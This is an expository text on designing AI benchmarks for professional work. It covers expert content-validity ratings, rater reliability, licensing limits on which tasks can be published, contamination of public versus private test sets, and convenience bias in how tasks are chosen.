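Personnel psychologists worked on this problem long before language models existed. As Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012), in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, recount, American civil rights laws and court cases had put employers under pressure to show that their tests reflected the job. In 1975 the industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe published a simple method. Each expert on a panel labels a test item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio is then

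CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

where N is the number of raters and n is the number who chose "essential". The ratio is 1 if everyone chose it, 0 if exactly half did and −1 if nobody did.

If 8 of 10 lawyers call a contract task essential, its content validity ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5, or 0.6. Published tables give different minimums for a panel of ten to keep a task. The task narrowly fails Lawshe's original minimum of 0.62 but passes the 0.52 that Wilson and colleagues recalculated. It fails the minimum of 0.80, or nine votes, that Ayre and Scally (2014) give in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*.

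All three tables are for the same kind of test, which calculates how likely the panel would be to agree at least this much if every rater tossed a coin. That probability must not exceed 5%. With ten coins, the chance of eight or more heads is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%, which is just over the limit. The chance of nine or more is 1.1%, so a panel of ten needs at least nine votes to pass the test.

Wilson and colleagues got a lower minimum because they replaced the exact probabilities with a smooth curve and did not adjust for votes being whole numbers. Their method puts the chance of eight or more heads at about 3%. Ayre and Scally also found that Wilson and colleagues had misread the output of a spreadsheet function, so their exact calculation was one vote too low for every panel size. The minimum in Lawshe's table correctly rises from 0.75 for eight raters to 0.78 for nine, because eight raters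 need seven votes and nine need eight, which is a slightly larger share. Wilson and colleagues had taken this rise for a mistake and set out to correct it.

The 2014 table is therefore the better choice for designers who want to use the ratio, though it has odd consequences for small panels. With five, six or seven raters, a task passes only if the vote is unanimous. With three raters, no task can pass, because raters voting at random would all approve a task one time in eight, which is too often to rule out chance. Even the final unanimous vote for OmegaUse-OfficeVal would have failed this test.

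With 40 raters, however, 26 votes are enough, so a task can pass even if 35% of the panel thinks it inessential. Passing only gives confidence that more than half of the profession would call the task essential, and having more raters doesn't make a task more important.

The strictness made sense for hiring. Wilson and colleagues argue that a table should err on the side of being too strict, because an employer may have to defend every item against the charge that it is unrelated to the job. A benchmark designer instead risks leaving out a whole area of work. With ten raters and a minimum of nine votes, a task that 70% of practitioners consider essential drops out 85% of the time.

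The content validity index is a related measure, common in nursing research. For a single item, it is the share of experts who rate the item relevant, usually by giving it 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. If eight of ten experts do so, the index is 0.8. For a set of items, the index is either the share of items that every expert rated relevant or the average of the items' scores. According to *The content validity index* (2006), nurse researchers use both methods, and it isn't always possible to tell which one they chose.

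The two versions of the content validity index can give very different results. Suppose five experts rate four tasks, and the tasks get 5, 5, 4 and 4 approvals. The share of tasks approved by every expert is 0.5, but the average approval rate is 0.9. Designers who report an index of 0.9 should therefore say how they calculated it. Despite the name, neither version measures whether the set of tasks covers the field.

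### When nearly every task gets top marks

GDPval, whose experts wrote tasks from their own jobs, shows another limit of ratings, which is that they can cluster near the top of the scale. Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean representativeness rating of 4.43 out of 5 for the full set of 1,320 tasks. The median is 5, and at least three quarters of the tasks are rated 4 or higher.

The representativeness ratings are high, but they help little in choosing between tasks. A designer who wanted the 100 most representative tasks would find at least 660 tied for first place, and a cut-off of 4 would remove at most a quarter of the set. The experts did use the middle of the scale when they rated difficulty, where the mean is 3.20 and the median is 3. Their representativeness ratings were concentrated near the top, partly because authors had revised their tasks until reviewers were satisfied.

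GDPval's reviewers came mainly from its task writers. OpenAI's researchers first read all the tasks to find people who consistently wrote good ones, then trained those people as reviewers. The best became lead reviewers, who picked and mentored others. This is a sensible way to keep standards consistent, but a professional who thought GDPval's format misrepresented the job was unlikely to excel at writing tasks for it and so become a reviewer. The reviewers' approval is therefore weaker evidence than outsiders' approval would be.

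GDPval has some evidence from additional experts, whom OpenAI brought in to grade the finished work. These graders spent more than an hour on the average comparison, so they knew the tasks well, and they had less reason to defend them than the task writers did. They rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would be in real life, although clear instructions are only one part of being representative. Pairs of graders agreed 71% of the time on which deliverable was better. That figure is sometimes useful for judging model scores, but it doesn't measure how often experts would agree about the tasks themselves.

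Comparisons could also help when too many ratings fall near the top of the scale. A reporter could see two tasks and say which is closer to a normal week's work, instead of rating each from 1 to 5. The reporter has to choose even if both are realistic, and enough choices produce a ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues already have graders rank deliverables against each other in this way.

### How well do workers agree about their own jobs?

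Personnel psychologists have collected far more task ratings than benchmark designers have. Dierdorff and Wilson, in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, combined 299 estimates of reliability from 46 studies. Some estimates measure whether different people give the same task similar ratings, and others measure whether the same person gives similar ratings on two occasions. After adjusting for the number of raters and the length of the questionnaires, they found that ratings of specific tasks were more reliable than those of general work activities. People who held the job gave less reliable ratings than job analysts and technical experts did.

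Low agreement among practitioners, as in that last result, isn't always error, because two people with the same job title may have quite different jobs. One court reporter may spend the week in trials while another reads filings, and they would be right to disagree about how important summarising a judgment is. Two analysts who have read the same job description might agree more closely just because neither does the work.

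The wording of the question also affects how reliable the ratings are. Dierdorff and Morgeson (2009), in *Effects of descriptor specificity and observability on incumbent work analysis ratings*, studied how 47,137 workers in more than 300 occupations rated the importance of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and personal traits. When an item was vague and hard to observe, as traits are, more of the variation came from the individual rater and reliability fell. A designer will therefore learn more by asking lawyers to rate "compare a contract's termination clause with the company's standard terms" than "legal analysis" or "attention to detail".

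More raters also help. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to adjust for panel size, gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.3, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has 0.81. Going from three raters to ten makes a large difference, while going from ten to thirty adds only another 0.12.

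But averaging only cancels errors that go in different directions. If all ten raters overvalue the same kind of task, the average will overvalue it too, even if the ratings are reliable.

### Who rates, and what they see

One cause of such shared errors is the choice of panel. Most of the clinicians who checked MedHELM's list came from one university. OmegaUse-OfficeVal's tasks are work that an office gives to a junior employee, such as an assistant or intern, but senior experts cast the votes. A senior manager probably knows which documents the office needs, but an assistant is more likely to know how long they take and which ones nobody reads.

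A task's mean rating can also depend on how many people from each specialty are on the panel. Suppose a panel has six contract lawyers and four litigators, and a candidate task is finding contradictions in a witness's testimony. The litigators all rate it 5 and the contract lawyers all rate it 1, so the mean is 2.6 and the task is dropped. With six litigators and four contract lawyers giving the same ratings, the mean would be 3.4.

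*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such disagreements. The same output can belong to different jobs. A table of figures from several reports may be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and each profession judges it by its own standards. Designers can name the occupation and purpose in the task description so that raters at least judge the same thing. They can also calculate ratings separately for each specialty and keep a task that scores highly among the people who do it. The survey behind WORKBank similarly let workers rate only tasks they knew.

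Even a well-chosen panel may misjudge a task if it sees only a short description. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, at least two of the three experts had to judge each task feasible for a person, and all three later agreed that it could run normally. Zhou and colleagues then paid 20 annotators with basic office skills to do the tasks. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt counted as the human result. The average score was only 27.79 out of 100, and on 29% of the tasks the best attempt scored zero.

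The experts may still have been right about feasibility. The scoring is strict, since a file that fails any one of the basic usability checks gets zero, and the annotators were doing junior work for a study instead of for their own boss. The problem may lie with the annotators, the grading or the tasks. Still, it didn't show up in the experts' votes, only when people tried to do the work.

Shi and colleagues made such a trial part of the selection. After scoring a task on paper, their experts carried it out in the software and ran the program that grades it. They recorded whether the program checked what the instructions asked for, whether a failure came from unclear wording or from the software, and whether the key names, dates and amounts were unambiguous. Tasks that failed were revised or dropped. This takes far more time than a vote, but it finds faults that a description doesn't reveal.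 Designers could also get better practicality ratings by asking for them after the trial, when raters know what the task involves.

Another remedy is to divide a duty into parts and ask about each one separately. In *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a study of the accuracy of job ratings, detailed measures of what people do at work matched an outside job analysis better than short, overall judgements did. A lawyer rating "contract review" may think of the interesting negotiations and forget the hours of checking definitions. Separate questions make those hours harder to overlook, but they also make the questionnaire longer.

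### Pay and pride

Raters may have personal reasons to give high marks. A reporter who is proud of investigative work may call every investigative task essential, and someone who hopes for more paid reviewing may not want to reject too many tasks. OpenAI paid GDPval's experts well, which attracts experienced people but doesn't remove this concern. Paying reviewers the same amount whether they accept or reject a task would at least avoid a direct incentive to accept.

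There is some evidence that pride does not distort workers' ratings of their core tasks. In *The Relationship Between Conscientiousness, Work Attitudes, Job Performance, and Job Analysis Ratings*, Bhavsar studied 141 employees of a nonprofit organisation. Their ratings of core tasks were unrelated to their work attitudes, conscientiousness or job performance, while their ratings of "citizenship" activities, such as helping colleagues, were somewhat related to these measures. The study covered only one workplace, and its employees were not deciding which of their duties an AI system should learn. Still, it suggests that designers should worry less about pride when they ask about concrete duties than when they ask about being a good colleague.

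Some designers discard extreme ratings. For most of their tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked three experts to estimate a market price. They dropped the highest estimate if it was at least twice as far from the middle one as the lowest was, and the lowest if it was at least twice as far from the middle one as the highest was. They then averaged the remaining estimates. With estimates of $4, $5 and $12, for example, the highest is $7 from the middle and the lowest is $1 from it, so they would drop the $12 estimate and set the price at $4.50 instead of $7.

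This rule protects the price from one wild guess, but it also removes many ordinary estimates. It depends only on the ratio of the gaps between estimates, so $5.00, $5.10 and $5.40 lose their highest value even though the experts nearly agree. If three estimates are spread uniformly at random over a range, the rule discards one of them two-thirds of the time. It would be a bad rule for practicality ratings. If two contract lawyers rate a task 1 and the only litigator rates it 5, the rule would discard the litigator's rating, even though the litigator may be the only one who has ever done the task.

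For about a fifth of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, practitioners could give a price based on their experience of outsourcing similar work online, which is better than an estimate. Benchmark designers could ask about practical value in the same way, with questions such as "When did you last do this, and how long did it take?" A rater can look up the answer in a calendar, and two raters who disagree can find out why.

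## Why do designers require open licences, and what does that exclude?

A task can be impossible to publish even if every practitioner calls it essential. For example, a lawyer may say that reviewing supply contracts is the most useful task to test and have 500 of them on file, but the contracts are confidential. Designers therefore check licences as well as practitioners' ratings, and may exclude a task because of its licence.

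### What a benchmark needs permission to do

Suppose a designer wants to turn 500 annotated contracts from a university's website into a yes-or-no test. The designer needs permission to copy the files, adapt them (for instance, by cutting the contracts into clauses and adding questions) and redistribute the result so that others can run the test. The permission must also cover use by companies, because they build most of the leading models. A licence sets out which of these uses the owner allows, and on what conditions.

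Licence conditions can vary a lot within one benchmark. Guha and colleagues list a licence for each of LegalBench's 36 groups of tasks. Contributors chose the licences for new tasks, and tasks adapted from an existing dataset keep that dataset's licence.

| Licence | Task groups | What it means for someone who reuses the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution (Creative Commons) | 26 | may do all four things, with credit to the source |
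| MIT, a short software licence | 3 | much the same, if they keep the copyright notice |
| Share-alike | 1 | must release any adapted version on the same terms |
| Non-commercial | 5 | may not use the tasks mainly for commercial gain |
| Non-commercial and share-alike | 1 | both of these restrictions |

Attribution requires little more than a list of credits. Share-alike is harder to satisfy when a designer merges datasets. If a designer merged LegalBench's share-alike tasks with its non-commercial ones, the share-alike licence would require the new dataset to allow commercial use, which the non-commercial licence forbids. LegalBench avoids the conflict by keeping each group under its own licence.

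Non-commercial terms have a larger effect on what a benchmark can measure. It is debatable whether testing a company's own chatbot counts as commercial use, and a cautious legal department may decide that it does. A company that drops LegalBench's six non-commercial groups keeps the other 30 but loses much of the material about ordinary people's legal problems. The six include questions about consumer contracts, two of the three groups on privacy policies, and a group built from forum posts in which members of the public describe their legal troubles. Only that last group and one about corporate lobbying test whether a model can spot the legal issue.

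Every LegalBench group has a stated licence, but designers will also come across datasets that have none. In most countries copyright applies automatically, so a missing licence generally means the owner hasn't given permission. The designer can ask the owner for permission, or publish only the questions, with a program that fetches the documents from the original website. In the second case, the test breaks if the owner takes the documents down.

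A licence settles only copyright. Some of LegalBench's forum posts contain sensitive personal information, and people who appear in its court documents did not separately consent to being in a benchmark. Guha and colleagues respond that the court documents were already public. That is reasonable for court filings, but it would not work for medical records, because a hospital would have to protect its patients' privacy even if it owned the copyright in their records.

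### What openness is good for, and what it costs

Outsiders can rerun an open test, look for mistakes and correct them. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, shows how much this can matter. It has AI agents fix bugs or add features in existing software, then runs tests on the result. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct solutions. Others passed incomplete solutions. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

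The auditors needed the instructions, tests and reference solutions to find these faults. They could not have found them in a closed set, where readers can rely only on the designer's own checks.

The main drawback of openness is that published items can end up in models' training data. A model may then reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Guha and colleagues were concerned about this and recorded which LegalBench tasks were already online. Of the 36 task groups, nine came from published datasets, and contributors had already posted another nine. More than half of the individual tasks were already online, because the two largest groups, CUAD and MAUD, were both public. The other 18 groups were new, but they went online with LegalBench, so later models may have been trained on them.

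Once a test is open, a rising score is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound tasks make up only 70%. Lax tests explain some of these passes. Memory of the published solutions might explain others, but we can't tell how many from the score.

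### Work that designers cannot release

Confidential work products, such as a law firm's client memos or a bank's plan for an acquisition, rarely carry an open licence, so a benchmark built only from open material will lean towards documents that are already public, such as court judgments and company filings. LegalBench contains no confidential data. Guha and colleagues point out that many legal documents never appear in print or online, and that some are available only on paper or by special request.

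Some designers use confidential material and do not release it. In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 11 long writing tasks from nine fields. They keep the data for four tasks private: drafting a statement of facts for a court, giving feedback in education, diagnosing patients, and reporting on companies' environmental and social records. These tasks account for 400 of the benchmark's 1,050 test items.

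An open-licence requirement would have excluded the court task. Legal experts supplied transcripts from real juvenile court proceedings about child welfare and parents' rights, and the model has to turn them into a full account of the case. Lawyers often spend 20 to 40 hours or more on such a document. The task has the longest inputs in the benchmark and is also the hardest, since none of the 11 models in the 2025 test scored more than 7.9 out of 100.

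Leaving out the private tasks would also have changed the ranking, so someone who could rerun only the public tasks would have found a different winner. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first, with an average of 26.8 over all 11 tasks. On the seven public tasks, it averages 24.8 and comes sixth, behind GPT-4o mini at 26.4. These margins are small, so the result is weak evidence of which model is better.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, designers must also send private data to that developer to test it. Ruan and colleagues raise this concern about the models that grade answers. They found that Qwen2.5-72B, which anyone can download and run locally, gave scores that correlated at 0.88 with those from GPT-4o. A hospital could therefore keep the grading in-house, but it would still need an agreement with a company to test that company's closed model.

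Bedi and colleagues classify 14 of the 35 medical benchmarks in MedHELM as public, 7 as gated, which means that researchers must apply for approval, and 14 as private. They cite privacy, regulation and the wish to keep the data out of model training as reasons for not releasing the private ones. Of the 13 benchmarks the team built from scratch, 12 use electronic health records, which helps explain why so much of the collection is closed.

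Gated access is a useful compromise because approved researchers can still rerun the test and find mistakes in it. But an outside group could rerun at most 21 of the 35 benchmarks and would have to trust the scores on the team's leaderboard for the other 14.

Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index*, chose a different split. They keep 400 cases from their benchmark, APEX, closed and have released another 100 under an attribution licence, along with the software that runs the test. The cases come from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care doctor.

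Even APEX's closed cases contain no confidential work. The team told its experts not to use any source behind a paywall or under a restrictive licence, and to create documents themselves if nothing suitable was freely available. One of the open cases, for example, asks for the returns on buying a European wholesaler of heating and cooling equipment, and comes with a spreadsheet of the company's finances that would be secret in a real deal. Keeping the 400 cases closed protects them from being used in training, but it doesn't add the files that professionals handle. The cases' realism therefore depends on how well the experts imitate those files, including their gaps and mistakes.

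The team also tested ten models on both sets. The rankings were almost the same, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places, but nine of the ten models scored lower on the open cases. GPT-5.1 fell from 59.4% to 48.2%. If the models had seen the open answers in training, we would expect them to score higher on those cases. The gap is more likely to exist because the two sets contain different work, with an average of 1.8 source documents in an open case and 3.7 in a closed one. A company that practises on the open cases can learn roughly where its model ranks, but not what score to expect on the closed ones.

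### Does open code stand in for private code?

SWE-Bench Pro is a more direct test of whether open material can replace closed work, because it has tasks of both kinds. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide the benchmark into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open software projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open projects, and Scale AI keeps these tasks private.
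- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI acquired from start-ups.

All the open projects have copyleft licences. Anyone, including companies, may use the code, but whoever distributes a modified version has to release its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues chose these licences to discourage training on the code. They reason that code under permissive licences such as MIT is especially likely to be used as training data, while a company might avoid copyleft code because of the obligations attached. This reverses the usual licence filter by excluding projects with the most permissive terms, however useful their tasks would be to practitioners.

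Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the copyleft licence as a "legal deterrent". It can't be more than that, because the code is still on the public internet and outsiders can't check whether a given company left it out of its training data. On the forum Hacker News, a commenter who claimed to be one of the benchmark's creators called copyleft "a best attempt at decontamination" and said that only the commercial set is truly decontaminated.

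Deng and colleagues report these success rates for the six model versions that they ran on both the public and the commercial sets:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
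| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The public scores here come from runs limited to $2 and 50 turns per task, where a turn is one action by the agent. Scale AI says it used these limits for the paper's results, so the commercial scores presumably come from similar runs. Deng and colleagues also give a much higher public score of 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, which matches the Scale Labs leaderboard's figure for a run with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. About 25 of the 34 points between that score and the commercial 9.1% come from the larger budget, so the gap overstates how much the model loses on private code.

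On the fairer comparison, every model scores lower on private code. With only 276 commercial tasks, chance can move a score of around 16% by about four points in either direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the large drops for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it could explain the smaller drops for other models. Claude Opus 4.1 also replaces GPT-5 as the top scorer, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because Opus solved about 49 commercial tasks and GPT-5 about 43.

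More recent models show a similar pattern. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, copied the scores from Scale AI's two leaderboards in September 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 led both, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. GPT-5.4 was second on the public set with 59.1% but fourth on the commercial set with 43.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked above it on the commercial set despite scoring 51.9% on the public set. The best commercial score had nearly tripled since the original paper. Larger budgets account for some of this rise, but the rise also suggests that models have become much better at working on code that wasn't in their training data.

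The gap between the public and commercial sets has at least three possible explanations. Models may have trained on the public code, the start-ups' code may be harder to work with, or more of the commercial tasks may be broken. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks, so nobody outside Scale AI can rule out the third explanation. The choice of projects also affects scores. Deng and colleagues found that every model failed more than 90% of the time on some public projects, while certain models solved over half the tasks in others. The public set has only 11 projects, so a few easy ones could raise every model's score.

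Results for the held-out set would help a little. Its tasks are unpublished but come from the same kind of open project, so a lower score there would suggest that publishing the tasks had inflated the public results. Comparing the two sets wouldn't show the effect of having the code itself online, because the code for both is online. But Scale Labs says it won't put the held-out results on its public leaderboards.

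SWE-Bench Pro's open tasks thus roughly show which models are strong, but they overstate how well those models handle private code. Open tasks may overstate performance more in other fields. Companies and volunteers write software with much the same languages and tools, whereas a published court judgment has little in common with a confidential memo advising a client whether to settle.

### Licences first or ratings first?

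In the invented funnel for a contract benchmark, lawyers' ratings cut 40 candidate tasks to 25, and the licence check then cut those to 14. Suppose that 20 of the original 40 had an open licence. The full picture would be:

| | Open licence | No open licence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers consider it valuable | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Lawyers consider it rare or trivial | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

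If the lawyers rate every task before the licence check, the designer can fill in the whole table and list in the benchmark's documentation the 11 of 25 valuable tasks (44%) that are missing. If the licence check comes first, the lawyers approve the same 14 tasks but never see the 20 closed ones, so the designer can't tell how many of those are valuable.

Ratings of the surviving tasks don't show whether the missing tasks were important. A designer could truthfully report that lawyers approved every task in the benchmark, and a reader might take this to mean that the benchmark covers the important work. But if the 11 missing tasks included everything to do with negotiation, the lawyers' approval of the other 14 would not reveal this.

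A designer who knows which tasks the licence requirement excludes can ask an expert to write realistic substitutes, as in APEX, or arrange to test models privately on the real documents, as in MedHELM. Both options take time and money, so it helps to know which excluded tasks are worth the effort.

Suppose designers want to keep the ten highest-rated of 40 tasks, but only four of those ten have open licences. If they rate the tasks first and then check licences, they are left with four tasks. If they check licences first, they are left with ten. It is better to rate all 40, keep the ten best open tasks and publish the ratings of the closed tasks that ranked above them.

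This doubles the amount of rating. The lawyers may also have to judge the closed tasks from short descriptions, which are less reliable than finished tasks. But a designer only needs to know roughly what is missing, and a description such as "advise a client whether to accept a settlement" is enough for that without revealing anything about a particular client.

Even if practitioners rate the candidate datasets before the designer checks licences, the ratings will miss any work that those datasets don't cover. People mostly publish datasets made from documents they are free to share, so licensing has already limited the pool before the designer sees it. It is therefore better to have practitioners rate a list of duties, such as O*NET's, as well as a list of datasets.

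Ruan and colleagues' selection criteria include real-world importance and, for tasks adapted from existing datasets, public availability. Their list doesn't include the number of tasks that failed each criterion, so it doesn't show how much each one excludes in practice. Their diagnosis task also shows that public availability is a looser requirement than an open licence. They adapted the task from an existing dataset but keep its data private, so a dataset that counts as publicly available isn't necessarily free to republish.

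The cases that APEX lost to its rule against restricted sources would be hard to count, because the rule applied while the experts were still looking for material. A banker who thought of a good case, then remembered that the documents were confidential, would have written a different one, and nobody would know about the first. If each of the 137 experts working with Benchek and colleagues had made a one-line note whenever this happened, the notes would have been a useful list of the work that the rule excludes.

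## What goes unmeasured when tasks are chosen for convenience?

Even when its data are openly licensed, a task may never reach a benchmark because nobody has labelled the documents or because experts would disagree about the right answer. Designers tend to choose tasks with readily available data and answers that a program can check. Some include this convenience selection in their stated criteria, so readers can work out what the criteria exclude.

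### Criteria that favour convenient data

In *LexGLUE*, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) combined seven English legal tasks into one benchmark. They wanted tasks that were meaningful to legal practitioners and still hard for the models of the time, with public datasets and published documentation. They left out very small datasets, such as those with fewer than 5,000 documents, for sensible reasons: newcomers might want to train simple models, which need many examples, and scores on small test sets are unstable. But they applied this limit loosely to the data on unfair consumer contracts, which come from only 50 terms of service and pass 5,000 only if every sentence counts as a document.

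These criteria produced a benchmark made up almost entirely of classification tasks. In six of the seven tasks, the model labels a text, for example with the human rights articles that a state violated or the subject area of a US Supreme Court opinion. In the seventh, it picks the missing summary of a ruling from five options. For most of the tasks, the answers came with the documents because a court or an archive had already recorded them. The European Union's Publications Office, for example, tags every EU law with subject terms, and the model has to reproduce those tags. In practice, archivists do this work rather than lawyers. None of the tasks requires the model to write text, partly because the models that Chalkidis and colleagues tested were built to classify it.

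LexGLUE also simplifies its tasks. One dataset of contract provisions originally had about 12,500 categories, and LexGLUE keeps only the 100 most frequent. A model can therefore get a perfect score without recognising any rare type of clause, even though those may be the clauses for which a lawyer most needs a second reader.

Zhang, Takeuchi and colleagues at IBM applied similar rules to a wider range of fields in *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They gathered 25 public datasets from finance, law, climate and cyber security, and excluded any that had no reference answers or fewer than 100 test cases. Requiring reference answers would exclude a task like the hypothetical legal department's memo.

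The second rule excludes tasks that are expensive to label, but it has a statistical justification. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

where n is the number of test items. This comes to 4.6 percentage points with 100 items and 10.2 points with 20. The rule therefore gives steadier scores, at the price of every task for which experts could only afford to prepare 20 cases.

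The IBM suite has ten finance datasets but only three for climate and sustainability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of open, well-labelled datasets. These three contain Reddit posts about climate change, tweets about wildfires and climate change, and claims on the web that the model has to summarise. A company's sustainability staff probably spend more of their time on emissions data and suppliers' reports.

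Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are "mostly conventional", though they argue that such tasks still matter and that a general model may do worse on text full of industry terms. That is a fair defence of each dataset, but a company that sees "climate and sustainability" on a list of results could easily assume that the models were tested on the kind of work its climate team does.

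### How common is convenience?

Bean and colleagues reviewed how designers chose test items for 445 language model benchmarks, including general ones. Designers took all their items from readily accessible datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and some of their items in another 27.0%. The total is therefore about 39%, although a later passage of the review gives it as 27.0%. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling.

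Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, even though the standard for "complete" is not very demanding. The reviewers give the example of writing a database query from a question in plain English. By contrast, 40.7% used at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.

Grading followed a similar pattern. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

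Bean and colleagues also found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones. A task first chosen because its data were easy to download can therefore stay in use for a long time, since later teams may adopt it because it is already a benchmark.

### How much work can a fully automatic test reach?

A test is cheapest when nobody has to write it, run it or mark it. To find out how much office work such a test could reach, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, took 2,058 core tasks from O*NET. The tasks belong to 123 occupations in business and finance, management, and computing. The selection and testing went in steps:

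1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials that a practical exam on each task would need, and judged whether a remote exam was feasible.
2. The researchers kept the tasks that needed no tools and no materials other than text and data.
3. For each remaining task, a language model wrote an exam with invented materials, an answer key and a program to mark the answers.
4. Automatic checks removed faulty exams, such as those whose own answer key did not get full marks.

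Only 149 tasks, or 7.2%, remained after the second step. The share was 9.8% in business and finance, 6.9% in management and 3.9% in computing. Claude's exams passed the checks for 83% of the 149 remaining tasks.

The 7.2% depends heavily on the ban on tools. By del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's count, 11% of the tasks need no tools. If models can call functions, operate a computer and browse the web, the total rises to about 68%, before any check on the materials or on whether an exam is practical. Current agents can do all three. The harder part now is building a realistic setting for each task and a reliable way to grade the result.

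The exams also tested only part of some of the 149 tasks. For example, treasurers and controllers monitor and evaluate accounting staff and recommend promotions and dismissals. Models averaged 79.9% on exams about this duty, but they judged imaginary employees from a page of text. A controller also has to notice who is struggling, work out why, and tell them.

### What clinicians wanted and what researchers tested

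Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022) compared the available medical benchmarks with what practitioners wanted in *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs*. They catalogued 450 clinical and biomedical datasets, most of them from a literature search in November 2020. Anyone could download 28.2% of them, and researchers could register for or request access to another 22.6%.

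The catalogue included 135 clinically relevant benchmarks. Of these, 117 tested a technical step that might help a clinical system, such as classifying passages of medical text. Only 18 tested a task that clinicians or patients would want done, such as answering a question about an X-ray.

Blagec and colleagues then used an earlier study in which health professionals had rated how much they wanted to automate each of their duties, a form of delegation preference. They took the 15 highest-rated duties that language technology could help with and found no directly relevant benchmark for 11 of them. The table lists eight of the duties.

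| Place on the list | Duty | Directly relevant benchmarks | Indirectly relevant benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write reports or evaluations | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Enter patient or treatment data into computers | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Develop treatment plans | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Schedule procedures or appointments | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Process billing information | 0 | 3 |
| 11 | Review professional literature | 4 | 9 |
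| 14 | Gather information from patient histories | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | Process X-rays or other medical images | 9 | 24 |

The duty with by far the most benchmarks came last. Even the three benchmarks for writing reports seem to be about describing X-rays and tissue samples, so a doctor who wanted help with discharge letters would have found no benchmark for them.

Blagec and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gaps. Patient records are private, so researchers often test models on one hospital's data and can't release the data. Researchers may also have put diagnosis and treatment ahead of paperwork, although paperwork takes up much of clinicians' time. The team also counted only benchmarks that were public or available on request, which explains some of the zeros. A hospital's private test of appointment scheduling, for example, would have been left out.

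These figures are dated, since the search took place two years before the release of ChatGPT. MedHELM, the medical collection from 2025, also covers administrative work, but its 14 private benchmarks would not have counted in 2022 either. Researchers have started to test the neglected duties, but outsiders still can't run many of the tests.

### Agent benchmarks and the American labour market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for the whole American economy. They collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with a total of 72,342 tasks. Many tasks were near-copies of each other, so the team drew a sample of 10,288 that kept most of the variety.

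GPT-5 then read each sampled task and matched it to O*NET's job families, such as "Legal", and to its work activities, such as "Getting Information". A task could match several of each. When people checked 90 of the matches, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time. To find where agents could in principle do the work, the team also had a Claude model label each O*NET task as digital or physical.

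The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of American employment. Other fields with a lot of digital work received very little attention:

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of 19,179 examples. This total is larger than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task counts once for each job family it matches. Legal work's 0.3% is roughly 60 examples.

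The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the model that labelled O*NET's tasks had to choose between "digital" and "physical", with no option for work that consists of dealing with people. If it classified work such as a manager's talks with an unhappy employee as "digital", the 88% is too high.

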